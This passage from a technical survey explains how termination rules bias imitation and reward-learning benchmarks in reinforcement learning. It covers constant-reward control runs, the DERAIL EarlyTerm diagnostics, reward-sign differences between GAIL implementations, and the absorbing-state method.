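| Reacher | no | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, the supposedly neutral reward fails as completely as the one that is always negative. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, where the agent can't end the episode, the choice of reward formula makes little difference. The discriminator had the same training objective in every column, so the demonstrations are unlikely to have caused the failures.

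Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people think, because −log(1 − D) worked on every task tested. The tasks can't support that conclusion, because none of them would penalise an agent for delaying. Staying upright helps in four of them, and episode length is fixed in the other two.

Chirra and colleagues found a similar split. AIRL's reward did slightly better than GAIL's on simulated robots with episodes fixed at 1,000 steps, but it did poorly on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games whose episodes vary in length. They think the poor MinAtar results were likely caused by AIRL's rewards being mostly negative.

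Jena and colleagues' own results look much better for the neutral reward. On five small grid tasks that end at a goal, a door or a strip of lava, agents trained with it succeeded in 91 to 100 per cent of episodes. Agents trained with GAIL's usual reward almost never succeeded, but those trained with log D did so in 83 to 100 per cent of episodes. The neutral reward's lead over log D is not very secure, because the experiments used only three random seeds. All five tasks require the agent to finish, so log D's negative bias does limited harm. Even on the lava grid, agents trained with log D reached the goal 85 per cent of the time, which suggests that a trained discriminator can outweigh the incentive to take the nearest ending.

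The choice of learning algorithm matters too. When Wang replaced PPO with TD3, an algorithm that reuses old experience, agents trained with the neutral reward imitated the expert well on BipedalWalker. Wang doesn't explain why. So a reward's sign is a good reason to suspect a bias, but it doesn't determine the result on its own.

### How much of a trained reward is constant

If the reward is just a constant, only its sign matters. A trained discriminator's reward is more like a constant plus some information, so the constant's size matters too.

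The last column of Wang's table shows results for the reward e^D, which gives at least 1 at every step, even when the discriminator rejects the behaviour outright, and 1.65 when D = 0.5. On HalfCheetah and Reacher the extra 1 makes no difference, as the formula for fixed-length episodes predicts. On the robots that can fall, e^D does worse than −log(1 − D), although both are always positive. Wang suspects that rewarding obviously wrong behaviour so highly harms early training. The scores are also consistent with an agent that has learned little beyond surviving, though they don't show how long its episodes lasted.

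GAIL's usual reward has a smaller constant part. Chirra and colleagues recorded the discriminator's estimates of ln(P/Q) while training agents on MinAtar's version of Space Invaders. Many lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2, which they associate with random behaviour. A perfect imitator, at 0, receives a reward of 0.69 at every step. An agent at −1 receives 0.31, or 45 per cent as much, and an agent at −2 receives 18 per cent as much. Even with a trained discriminator, then, an agent receives a good deal of reward merely for staying in the game.

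Chirra and colleagues also had a language model propose new reward formulas and kept those that brought the policy closest to the expert on this game. The best formula is also always positive, but it falls much faster, giving 0.25 at a ratio of 0 and only 0.03 at −1. Its normalised score on the game was 12.5 per cent higher than GAIL's. They attribute this partly to near-random behaviour receiving almost no reward.

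## Running controls with uninformative rewards

An evaluator can find out how much of a score comes from leakage by repeating the tested run with a reward that contains no information from demonstrations or feedback. Any hidden score the agent earns in this *control run* comes from the environment and the learning algorithm.

### Setting up the runs

1. Write down every setting of the tested run, including the environment version, the reinforcement learning algorithm, the discount factor, the number of training steps, the treatment of time limits and the random seeds.
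2. Find the place in the code where the learned reward reaches the reinforcement learning algorithm, and replace the reward there. Leave everything else alone.
3. Train with a positive constant at every step, then with the same constant made negative, then with the reward from an untrained discriminator whose weights stay frozen. For GAIL, ln 2 is a natural size for the constant, because that is the reward when D = 0.5.
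4. Score these policies in the same way as the tested one, and record how long their episodes last and how far the robot travels.

Training with a constant positive reward shows how much an agent can score by avoiding the end of the episode, and training with a constant negative reward shows how much it can score by ending the episode quickly. Both controls are worth running even when the right sign looks obvious from the termination rules, because the rules are easy to misread.

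The frozen network tests the reward formula together with the environment. An untrained discriminator's output is usually close to 0.5, so GAIL's formula gives a positive reward and log D a negative one. With AIRL's formula, the sign depends on the random initialisation, since an output of 0.52 gives a reward of 0.08 and an output of 0.48 gives −0.08. Each seed therefore needs a freshly initialised network. The output also varies slightly between states, so the agent may learn arbitrary preferences among them. If the frozen network and the constant of the same sign give similar scores, this variation doesn't matter.

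A run with zero reward is a useful extra control because some algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, also reward the agent for acting unpredictably, which can itself work as a survival bonus. It isn't enough alone, because rewards that carry no information about balancing a pole can still raise returns on CartPole. In *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026), agents trained on CartPole with zero reward averaged a return of 9.3 over 30 seeds. Agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states averaged 62, and agents rewarded for reaching states they predicted badly averaged 81.

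Some codebases rescale rewards before the agent receives them. If the code subtracts the average reward, as Christiano and colleagues' method does, a constant reward becomes zero. Inserting the constant after the subtraction measures how well an agent can score in the environment without an informative reward, while inserting it before measures how much of that score this particular method could achieve from a constant.

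A control can also score low for reasons unrelated to leakage. A learning rate that works for the learned reward may not work for a constant one, so the control should get as much tuning as the method did. Training once on the true reward also helps, because if the agent can't learn the task even then, a low control score is no evidence that the environment is free of leaks.

By default, the imitation library does not allow GAIL, AIRL or preference comparisons to be trained on variable-length episodes. Setting `allow_variable_horizon=True` overrides this check, and the documentation lists investigating the bias from variable-length episodes as a legitimate reason to do so.

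### An untrained discriminator on Hopper

Kostrikov and colleagues ran the frozen-network control on Hopper. Their discriminator output 0.5 for every state-action pair, so the reward was 0.69 at every step. (amy12xx gives the reward as 0.5, which was the discriminator's output, but the difference doesn't affect which policy is best.) Without using any demonstrations, the agent reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioural cloning.

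The agent's return of 1,000 equals the total survival bonus for a full episode, so the agent had probably learned to balance without going anywhere.

Behavioural cloning was easier to beat because the researchers had thinned the demonstrations, leaving it only about 200 state-action pairs to learn from in their main comparison. The result is still a problem for the benchmark, because an agent with no information about the expert beat one that had some.

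The control earns only a third of the expert's return on Hopper, so it doesn't fully explain GAIL's performance there. When a GAIL agent matches the expert, the trained discriminator is the most likely source of the other two-thirds.

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) ran a near-replication in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*. Their method clones the expert's behaviour, derives a reward from the cloned policy, and then improves the policy by reinforcement learning. As a check, they replaced the derived reward with +1 at every step and trained with ten seeds. The constant was enough for Hopper but not for Walker2d. They also tried −1 at every step on simulated robot-arm tasks that end when the arm succeeds. This was enough for Lift, which involves simply picking something up, but not for the harder NutAssemblySquare, which involves fitting a nut onto a peg. On all the tasks, the derived reward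 did about as well as the constant or better.

These agents had already cloned the expert before training on the constant reward began, so the experiment measures only what the derived reward adds to the cloned policy. The cloned start may also explain why agents trained on a constant reward solved Hopper here but earned only a third of the expert's return in Kostrikov and colleagues' experiments. If a cloned robot already hops forward and its main fault is falling over, it needs only a reward for staying up. A method that starts from a cloned policy should therefore have two sets of controls, one starting from the cloned policy and one from random weights, with the cloned policy's score reported beside them.

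### Staying alive in Atari games

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) is a more thorough example, because it includes the control for seven games. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of noise to the cloned policy, and learns a reward that ranks the less noisy behaviour higher. A function then makes the learned reward positive, so D-REX might only have been teaching agents to stay alive. To test this, the researchers trained agents in the same setup but with a reward of +1 at every step.

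| Game | Best demonstration | Behavioural cloning | D-REX | +1 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −10 | −5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

The constant reward beat behavioural cloning on four games: Beam Rider, Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. On those games it earned between 56 and 77 per cent of D-REX's score. D-REX is promoted mainly for its ability to outperform the best demonstration, but a constant reward also did so on three of the games.

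On Enduro and Seaquest, agents trained with the constant reward learned nothing useful, because the episode continues even if the player does nothing. The results on these two games are the best evidence that D-REX learns something from its demonstrations. On Pong, the agent trained with the constant reward outscored D-REX, though both lost to their opponent. The scores come from the best of three training runs, so small differences in score don't mean much.

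Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, had already pointed out that a reward of +1 for each step alive is enough for a high score on Breakout. They were studying agents driven only by curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching states it predicts badly. To keep episode endings from helping the agents, they removed the end-of-episode signal, so losing the game became an ordinary transition.

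The curious agents still outscored random ones on at least 70 per cent of the Atari games. They also avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at laying out games so that exploring them leads players through the task. If so, the layout is a source of leakage unrelated to termination. A constant reward wouldn't detect it, so a curiosity reward is a good additional control for video games.

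### Controls on tasks that end at a goal

The negative constant is the important control for tasks that end on success. Jena and colleagues tested positive and negative constants on their five grid tasks by fixing D at 0.5. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes over three seeds, with 20 episodes each.

| Task | What ends the episode early | +0.69 at every step | −0.69 at every step | log D, trained discriminator |
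|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | reaching the goal | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| DoorKey | reaching a goal behind a locked door | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| GoToDoor | opening any of four doors, of which only the red one counts | 0 | 38 | 93 |
| RedBlueDoors | opening the blue door, which counts only after the red one | 0 | 0 | 83 |
| DistShift | reaching the goal or touching lava | 0 | 65 | 85 |

A perfect score on Empty is no evidence of imitation. DoorKey is a better test because the agent has to find the key and unlock the door before it can finish, and a constant reward doesn't help with either step. RedBlueDoors is the most convincing of the five tasks because an agent that only tries to end the episode quickly can go straight to the blue door, which always counts as a failure.

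Jena and colleagues attribute the constant reward's success on GoToDoor to chance: the agent goes to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. They report a success rate of 25 per cent in the text but 38 per cent in the table. The 65 per cent on DistShift is more surprising, since touching the lava also ends the episode. With only three seeds, that figure could come from two policies that almost always reached the goal and one that never did. All five tasks would have looked free of leakage if the researchers had run only the positive constant.

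The maze experiment by amy12xx used a less familiar kind of control, training the discriminator only on the agent's own behaviour. This control beat the real method on the mazes but failed on the grid with lava. amy12xx suspects that trying to match the demonstrations interfered with the leaked signal.

Besides the causes amy12xx suggests, exploration may explain why constant rewards failed on the same mazes. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every episode runs to the time limit and gives the same return under a constant reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from. In one of the mazes, even an expert needs about 60 steps to reach the goal. A discriminator that trains on the agent's own images may penalise unfamiliar images slightly less, which would send the agent into parts of the maze it hasn't visited. The discriminator would then act more like a curiosity reward than a constant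 one.

If an agent fails a task when trained with constant rewards, that is weak evidence that the task has no leak. Another control, which needs little extra code, is to remove the expert's data from the discriminator's training and leave the rest of the method running.

### What controls miss about falling

Termination cuts off rewards, and it also keeps the agent's experience concentrated on upright postures, where a gait is easier to discover. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) trained agents on the running robots with the true reward minus its survival bonus. Both algorithms tested learned to move when falling ended the episode, but neither succeeded when the episode continued after a fall.

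A constant-reward control can't capture this benefit, because it gives the agent no reason to move forward. The benefit appears only when the reward also carries information about direction or speed. A control score is therefore closer to a lower bound on how much the environment helps than to a full measure of it.

Recent work on walking robots often deliberately combines termination with a survival bonus. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) trains a robot to follow reference motions and ends the episode if its head or torso touches the ground or the two collide. The reward includes a survival term to keep the robot from trying to end episodes early at the start of training. *HuMBLE* (2026) adds a constant survival term to its motion-imitation reward for a similar reason. This is legitimate because both papers disclose the survival term and neither claims to have inferred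 its reward. Training the same robot on the survival term alone could still show what the reference motions contribute.

Robots can also learn to stand without a fall rule. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for staying in states where small disturbances would grow quickly if left uncorrected. Standing upright is one such state. Every training episode runs for a fixed number of steps, so the agent can't gain anything by making episodes longer. With this reward alone, a simulated human-like figure learned to swing itself up and stand.

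The environment still gave some help. Without extra damping in the joints, the swinging systems could collect reward by spinning freely and the hopper by thrashing about, so the researchers added damping to rule these behaviours out. They call this a limitation. By the definition used here it is also a form of leakage, because they chose the damping based on which behaviour they wanted.

For hopping and running, they added a reward for forward speed. A walker trained on speed alone averaged 4.41 metres per second, hardly slower than the 4.53 it reached with both rewards. But it moved by scooting along the ground, with its torso at a height of 0.46 metres instead of 1.19. The two walkers would have looked almost equally good if judged by speed or distance alone.

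### Reporting the score above the control

A simple way to include a control in the results is to move the zero of the normalised scale from the random policy to the best control:

adjusted score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

Here s is the method's normalised score and c is the normalised score of the best control. If a method scores 0.80 and the control scores 0.33, the adjusted score is (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.70. This rescaling is a suggestion, not an established metric, so a write-up should also give s and c.

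An adjusted score of 0.70 means the method closed 70 per cent of the gap between the control and the expert. It doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the behaviour came from demonstrations, because the demonstrations may also have taught the agent to stay upright. The adjustment reduces low scores the most. With the same control, a score of 0.40 falls to 0.10, while a method that matches the expert scores 1 on either scale. A negative score means the agent would have done better with the uninformative reward, as D-REX's agent would have on Pong.

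If we treat Jena and colleagues' success rates as normalised scores and adjust them for the control, the trained log D reward's score stays at 1.00 on DoorKey and 0.83 on RedBlueDoors. It falls from 0.93 to 0.89 on GoToDoor and from 0.85 to 0.57 on DistShift. Empty has no adjusted score because the control already reaches the maximum.

The adjustment magnifies random error. If a is the adjusted score and the errors in s and c are independent, its standard error is approximately

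√(SE(s)² + (1 − a)² × SE(c)²) / (1 − c)

With standard errors of 0.05 for both scores, the adjusted score of 0.70 above has a standard error of about 0.08. If the control had scored 0.90, the standard error would be at least 0.5, which is too large to tell good methods from bad ones. A benchmark with a control that high needs a very large number of seeds.

Averaging adjusted scores across tasks can also mislead, because the adjustment enlarges differences between methods most on the tasks where the control scores highest. If the control scores 0.33 on Hopper, a lead of 0.10 over another method becomes 0.15 after adjustment. On HalfCheetah, where a constant reward should leave the control near 0, the same lead stays at about 0.10. It is better to list the tasks separately.

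The adjusted score is also too generous when the control hasn't learned everything it could from the environment. On Humanoid, Watson and colleagues note that a return of around 5,000, or a normalised score of about 0.5, reflects the standing bonus, while locomotion earns around 9,000. Their own method stabilised the robot on some seeds but not all. If a constant-reward agent never learned to stand, its score would be close to zero, and a method that learned only to stand would keep an adjusted score of almost 0.5.

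Removing the survival bonus from the final score avoids that problem. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a two-legged robot with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, but left the bonus out when testing the policies. The robot trained with a bonus of 1 did best. With no bonus, it struggled to discover a basic walk. With a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the task, which a score that included the bonus would have rewarded.

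The survival bonus is also easy to subtract on Hopper. A policy that survives all 1,000 steps and returns 1,700 has half the return of the *SD2AIL* expert. Without the bonus, it has about 700 points against the expert's 2,402, or 29 per cent. A robot that hopped at the expert's speed of 2.4 metres per second but fell after 500 steps would also return about 1,700, but would have 1,200 points without the bonus. Episode length shows whether a robot needs to move faster or stop falling. Torso height is also worth reporting in tasks where a robot can keep moving after it falls.

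## Testing whether an algorithm favours long or short episodes

A control run measures how well an algorithm can score in one environment without learning the task, and it takes about as many resources as the experiment it checks. Testing the algorithm itself for a bias toward long or short episodes takes far fewer. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced a suite of small diagnostic tasks for imitation and reward learning, each designed to expose one kind of fault. Two of them, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm-, show whether an algorithm prolongs episodes or cuts them short regardless of what the expert did.

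### Two tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward

EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm- both adapt Kostrikov and colleagues' looping example, with three states and two actions. From state 0, either action leads to state 1. From state 1, one action leads back to state 0 and the other leads to state 2, which ends the episode. Otherwise, a time limit ends the episode after 10 steps. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm-.

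The only decision that matters is at state 1, where the agent either goes back or finishes. The expert always goes back in EarlyTerm+ and always finishes in EarlyTerm-, so the demonstrations show the correct choice directly.

An agent that starts in state 0 needs at least two steps to finish. A random policy finishes on half of its visits to state 1, so its episodes last 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) = 3.875 steps on average. The table gives the resulting returns, with normalised scores in brackets.

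| Policy | Average steps | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm- |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes back | 10 | 10 (1.00) | −10 (−3.27) |
| Random | 3.875 | 3.875 (0) | −3.875 (0) |
| Always finishes | 2 | 2 (−0.31) | −2 (1.00) |

Freire and colleagues note that scores on EarlyTerm- can fall below −3, and they clip negative scores at −1 to keep them in a similar range to the other tasks. The worst possible policy on EarlyTerm+, by contrast, scores only −0.31, which can mislead because it looks near-random on a chart even though the agent reliably does the wrong thing.

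Suppose an algorithm ignores the demonstrations and produces episodes of average length T in both tasks. Its normalised scores are

EarlyTerm+: (T − 3.875) / 6.125

EarlyTerm-: (3.875 − T) / 1.875

If an algorithm has a fixed preference for long or short episodes and beats the random policy on one task, it will do worse than the random policy on the other. An algorithm can therefore beat the random policy on both tasks only if its behaviour depends on the demonstrations or feedback. A single task isn't enough to test for this, because an algorithm can pass it with a fixed preference for long or short episodes.

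### Three versions of GAIL, two opposite biases

Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm for 500,000 steps with 15 random seeds, mostly on default settings. They calculated the expected returns exactly instead of estimating them from sample episodes. They also gave each algorithm as many steps of expert data as training steps, so a lack of demonstrations can't explain a failure.

Three implementations of GAIL gave conflicting results on EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm-. The versions in the imitation and Stable Baselines libraries matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm-. The version released by Justin Fu, the first author of the AIRL paper, did the reverse. Someone who tested only EarlyTerm+ would have concluded that Fu's version was broken and the other two worked.

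GAIL can fail a task that involves only one decision, even after its discriminator has been shown the expert's choice about 250,000 times. The agent maximises total reward over the episode, and the number of steps can affect that total more than the reward for the right move does.

In EarlyTerm-, training with GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), pushes an agent that is still acting at random towards looping between states 0 and 1 instead of finishing. To simplify the sums, we treat the two actions at state 0 as one move, ignore discounting and assume the agent expects no reward after the time limit. The optimal discriminator then gives the same rewards as in the earlier looping example: 0.69 for moving from state 0 to state 1, 1.10 for finishing and 0 for going back. Finishing at the first opportunity returns 1.79, while going back every time returns 3.47, from five rewards of 0.69.

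As the agent finishes less often, the discriminator raises the reward for finishing. If the agent finishes on a fraction p of its visits to state 1, that reward is ln((1 + p)/p). The ten-step limit makes this correction stronger than in the example without a limit, because an agent that keeps going back may run out of time before it collects the reward. Even so, the two effects balance only when p is about 0.16, where episodes last about 7.3 steps and the normalised score is about −1.8. Real training may settle somewhere else, but this result is at least consistent with GAIL doing worse than random while its discriminator works as intended.

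A reward of log D would cause the opposite failure on EarlyTerm+. With the agent again acting at random, copying the expert for ten steps gives a total reward of −5.49. Finishing at once gives −0.69 minus the penalty for a move the expert never makes. Finishing therefore gives the higher reward unless that penalty exceeds 4.80, which requires D to be below 0.01. A discriminator is unlikely to output a value that low early in training.

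### Where the sign comes from in the code

The original GAIL paper gives the policy a cost of log D, where D is the probability that a state-action pair came from the policy. According to comments in the current code of the imitation library, its developers redefined D as the probability that the pair came from the expert, which turns the cost into log(1 − D), and then reversed the sign because their learner maximises a reward. The resulting reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, which fits the bias that Freire and colleagues observed. Tianshou, another reinforcement learning library, uses the same formula in its version of GAIL, so it probably has the same bias.

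Freire and colleagues inferred from the agent's behaviour that Fu's version used a negative reward. A reward of log D would produce that behaviour, but so would any other formula that is reliably negative. Choosing log D would not be an obvious mistake, because it rises as the policy's behaviour looks more like the expert's, just as −log(1 − D) does. In Wang's experiments the two formulas also scored almost the same on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length, so testing the code there would not have revealed the reward's sign.

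The codebases differ in more than the sign. Stable Baselines' *Source code for stable_baselines.gail.model* builds GAIL on TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that preceded PPO, while the current version of imitation lets the user choose the algorithm. In Freire and colleagues' tests, the Stable Baselines version scored well below the other two on four more tasks. One was NoisyObs, in which the agent must find the centre of a small grid while ignoring 20 irrelevant numbers in its observations. Those tasks run for a set number of steps, so a bias toward long or short episodes can't explain the gap. AIRL implementations also differed. On Parabola, where the agent has to trace a curve, imitation's version came close to the expert and Fu's did worse than random.

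AIRL's implementation in the imitation library has another source of bias, because it trains the policy on a different reward from the formula given earlier. That formula, log D − log(1 − D), is equal to r − log π(a | s) in this implementation, where r is the output of the reward network, but the library trains the policy on r alone. If the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, −log π is 0.69, so the agent receives 0.69 less per step than the formula suggests. When the discriminator is at chance, the formula gives zero and r is −0.69, which favours finishing early. The gap shrinks as the policy becomes less random, and a learning algorithm that separately rewards unpredictable actions can offset some of it. Determining whether an implementation favours long or short episodes therefore requires checking the reward the learner receives as well as the published formula.

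### Why preference comparisons can't determine the sign

Freire and colleagues also tested an implementation of learning from preference comparisons. Its results on the EarlyTerm tasks varied enormously between seeds, with some runs reaching expert level and others doing no better than random. The cause lies in the formula that turns predicted rewards into the probability of a preference, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

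P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

R₁ and R₂ are again the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant b to every reward leaves R₂ − R₁ unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine b.

The EarlyTerm tasks are an extreme case because the true reward consists of nothing but that constant. Compare two clips of two steps each:

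- **Clip 1:** the agent moves from state 0 to state 1 and back to state 0.
- **Clip 2:** the agent moves from state 0 to state 1 and on to state 2, ending the episode.

In EarlyTerm+ both clips have a true total reward of 2, and in EarlyTerm- both have a true total reward of −2. A judge who compares the totals has no preference in either task, so the feedback is identical even though the two tasks require opposite behaviour.

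Suppose one network starts out predicting a reward of 0.1 for every step and another predicts −0.1. The first gives each two-step clip a total of 0.2 and the second gives each a total of −0.2, so both predict a 50 per cent chance that the judge prefers clip 1, and neither prediction needs correcting. But an agent trained on the first network receives 1.0 for staying ten steps and 0.2 for finishing after two, so it learns to stay. An agent trained on the second receives −1.0 for staying and −0.2 for finishing, so it learns to finish.

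This matches Freire and colleagues' explanation. The implementation gave every clip the same reward, regardless of whether the clip ended the episode, so the agent kept whatever reward the network's random starting weights produced. In a task this small, a random reward has a good chance of being right.

Averaging over seeds can hide this. If half the agents stay and half finish, the mean return on EarlyTerm+ is 6, a normalised score of 0.35. Every agent scores either 1 or −0.31, but the mean makes the algorithm look as if it has partly learned the task. Plotting each seed separately shows the two groups.

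Shifting the predicted rewards to an average of zero, as Christiano and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem. The correct reward is the same at every step, so subtracting its average leaves zero everywhere and gives the agent nothing to learn from. Comparing whole episodes could help, because they differ in length. If the network predicts b at every step, a ten-step episode has a total 8b higher than a two-step one, and the predicted probability that the judge prefers the longer episode is 1/(1 + exp(−8b)). A judge who adds up the true rewards prefers the longer episode in EarlyTerm+ and the shorter one in EarlyTerm-, so training on these preferences pushes b towards the correct sign. But a person comparing a short video of a robot with a long one may judge by how well the robot moves and ignore the missing steps.

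### Running the tasks on a new algorithm

Both tasks remain available in seals, an open-source package of environments for testing imitation and reward learning. Its *Diagnostic Tasks* lists them as `seals/EarlyTermPos-v0` and `seals/EarlyTermNeg-v0`. Their episodes vary in length on purpose, so anyone using them with the `imitation` library must turn off its check for episodes of different lengths.

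The number of seeds matters when an algorithm's bias depends on its starting weights. If the bias is equally likely to be positive or negative, such an algorithm has a 1 in 8 chance of passing a given task on all three seeds, and a 1 in 64 chance of passing both tasks on all three. With 15 seeds, the chance of passing a given task on every seed is about 1 in 33,000.

The algorithm should run with the same reward code as in the main experiment, including any rescaling, because subtracting an average can change the reward's sign. The policy should also start from random weights. One that has already cloned the expert takes the right action at state 1, so it may pass the test before a bias in the reward has affected its behaviour.

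Passing both tasks is still weak evidence about a 1,000-step benchmark, because a small bias at each step adds up over a long episode. If an algorithm adds 0.01 to the reward at every step, then going back every time in EarlyTerm- instead of finishing at once takes eight more steps and gains only 0.08 from the bias, which a competent discriminator can easily outweigh. On Hopper, the same bias adds nearly 10 points if the robot stays up for 1,000 steps instead of falling almost immediately. Running copies of the two tasks with a 1,000-step limit would be a simple way to look for biases of that size.

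The EarlyTerm tasks also have only one way to end early, so they don't test whether an algorithm can tell a good ending from a bad one, as it must in a grid with both a goal and lava. They are unusually easy for the discriminator too, because it has to distinguish between two actions in one state. On a simulated robot, it must classify continuous positions, speeds and motor commands, and its errors make it more likely that a constant part of the reward determines what the agent does.

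The main limitation of the two tasks is that they test the algorithm, not the benchmark. An algorithm that passes both can still benefit from Hopper's fall rule whenever its learned reward is positive on average. Failing one of the tasks also doesn't prove that an algorithm's benchmark result came from leakage. For example, GAIL fails EarlyTerm-, but the control on Hopper reached only a third of the expert's return.

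## Handling what comes after termination

GAIL fails EarlyTerm- because a finished episode earns nothing more, while going back leads to another reward of 0.69. To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues proposed calculating rewards even after the episode ends. In their algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), termination moves the agent into an *absorbing state*, an artificial state that it never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for that state as it does for any other, so the demonstrations can determine whether ending an episode is good or bad.

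### The absorbing-state method

1. Add one number, the indicator, to every observation. It is 0 in ordinary states and 1 in the absorbing state, where all the other numbers are 0.
2. Check how each episode ended. If it ran out of time, leave it unchanged.
3. If it terminated, redirect its last transition to the absorbing state.
4. Append a transition from the absorbing state to itself. Orsini and colleagues record its action as zero.
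5. Do this for all the expert's episodes before training, and for each of the agent's episodes before storing it.
6. Train the discriminator on both sets of episodes, and calculate the absorbing state's reward with the same formula as every other reward.

The reinforcement learning code must also stop setting the future value to zero after a termination, or the new reward will never reach the agent.

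Write s_T and a_T for the last ordinary state and action, and s_A for the absorbing state. The return from the last step is then

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_A) + γ²r(s_A) + …

The usual treatment keeps only the first term. In DAC, the learner builds up the rest gradually, by repeatedly moving its estimate of the absorbing state's value, V(s_A), towards r(s_A) + γV(s_A). Summing the series gives the same answer in one step:

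R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_A) / (1 − γ)

Kostrikov and colleagues found this closed form much less stable. They don't explain why, but the large multiplier may be the reason. At γ = 0.99 the formula multiplies r(s_A) by 99, so a change of 0.1 in the discriminator's reward immediately moves the target by 9.9. Repeated updates starting from zero take 69 rounds to get halfway to the final value, which smooths out such changes.

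The table shows what the method does on Hopper. An expert that never falls doesn't enter the absorbing state, so the discriminator should give that state a low output. The table uses an output of 0.1 for both the absorbing state and the steps before the fall, with γ = 0.99.

| Reward | Stays up, D = 0.5 | Falls after 20 steps, no absorbing state | Falls after 20 steps, with absorbing state |
|---|---|---|---|
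| −log(1 − D) | 69.3 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| log D | −69.3 | −41.9 | −230.3 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | −40.0 | −219.7 |

With log D, the absorbing state removes the incentive to fall. It also fixes AIRL's problem early in training, because falling avoids no penalty if the absorbing state gives a reward of −2.20 per step like every other state. GAIL's usual reward already favoured staying up, so its ranking doesn't change.

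Adding an absorbing state helps GAIL's reward on tasks that end at a goal. In the three-state looping example, the direct route now earns a return of 97.7 under an optimal discriminator, compared with 96.4 for looping once. Kostrikov and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robot-arm tasks, reaching a block and pushing one block next to another, each as quickly as possible. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded 600 demonstrations. With GAIL's reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

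The absorbing state also encourages the agent to match the length of the expert's episodes. Each terminated episode contributes one absorbing transition, so shorter episodes give the absorbing state a larger share of the data. Suppose the expert reaches a goal in 10 steps, so the absorbing state makes up 1/11 of its data. If the agent takes 200 steps, the share in its data is 1/201, and an optimal discriminator outputs 0.95 for the absorbing state. If the agent takes only 5 steps, the output is 0.35. An agent that is slower than the expert therefore gets a higher reward for ending an episode than one that is faster.

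Thinning the demonstrations can upset this balance. Suppose an expert takes 200 steps to reach a goal, and a researcher keeps every twentieth step plus the absorbing transition. The absorbing state again makes up 1/11 of the expert's data, but only 1/201 of a perfect imitator's. GAIL's reward is then 2.96 per step in the absorbing state and about 0.65 elsewhere, so the agent gains by ending the episode as soon as possible, by any means. To avoid this, the researcher has to thin the absorbing transitions at the same rate or give them less weight.

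### Why a time limit needs different treatment

A Hopper expert that reaches step 1,000 hasn't fallen and could have kept hopping. If the code sends it to the absorbing state anyway, a timeout looks the same as a fall, because the absorbing state contains only zeros and the indicator. Once the agent survives as long as the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for the absorbing state, and GAIL's reward makes that state worth 69.3. Staying upright is also worth 69.3, so the agent loses no reward by falling. DAC therefore checks for a true termination before it changes an episode.

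*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) gives the matching rule for value estimates, which Stable Baselines3 applies at time limits. Unless the episode terminated, the learner adds γV(s′), the discounted value estimate for the next state s′, to the reward. Using this estimate in place of rewards the agent hasn't yet collected is called *bootstrapping*. With an absorbing state, the learner also bootstraps after a termination, because s′ is then the absorbing state.

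Pardo and colleagues use a small grid world to show what goes wrong without this rule. One goal is worth 50 and another 20, each move costs 1, and episodes last at most three steps. An agent that treats timeouts as terminations always heads for the nearest goal, even if it doesn't have time to reach it. An agent that bootstraps at the time limit heads for the goal worth 50, which is the right choice if the limit exists only for training.

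They also found large effects on the running robots, Hopper and Walker2d. They trained both with the PPO algorithm in episodes of at most 300 steps, then tested them for up to a million steps. Agents that bootstrapped at the time limit did significantly better than those that didn't. One Hopper trained on episodes of 200 steps hopped for at least a million, about two hours of simulated time.

Bootstrapping at the time limit matters more for algorithms that reuse old experience, as DAC does. As an agent improves, it reaches the time limit in different states, so old transitions mark episode endings in different states from new ones. Pardo and colleagues repeated an earlier grid-world experiment in which learning got much worse as the store of old transitions grew. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, the size of the store made almost no difference.

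For tasks that really end at a fixed time, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the remaining time to the observation. With this addition, their Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. Without it, and with no discounting, some agents learned to stand still and collect the survival bonus.

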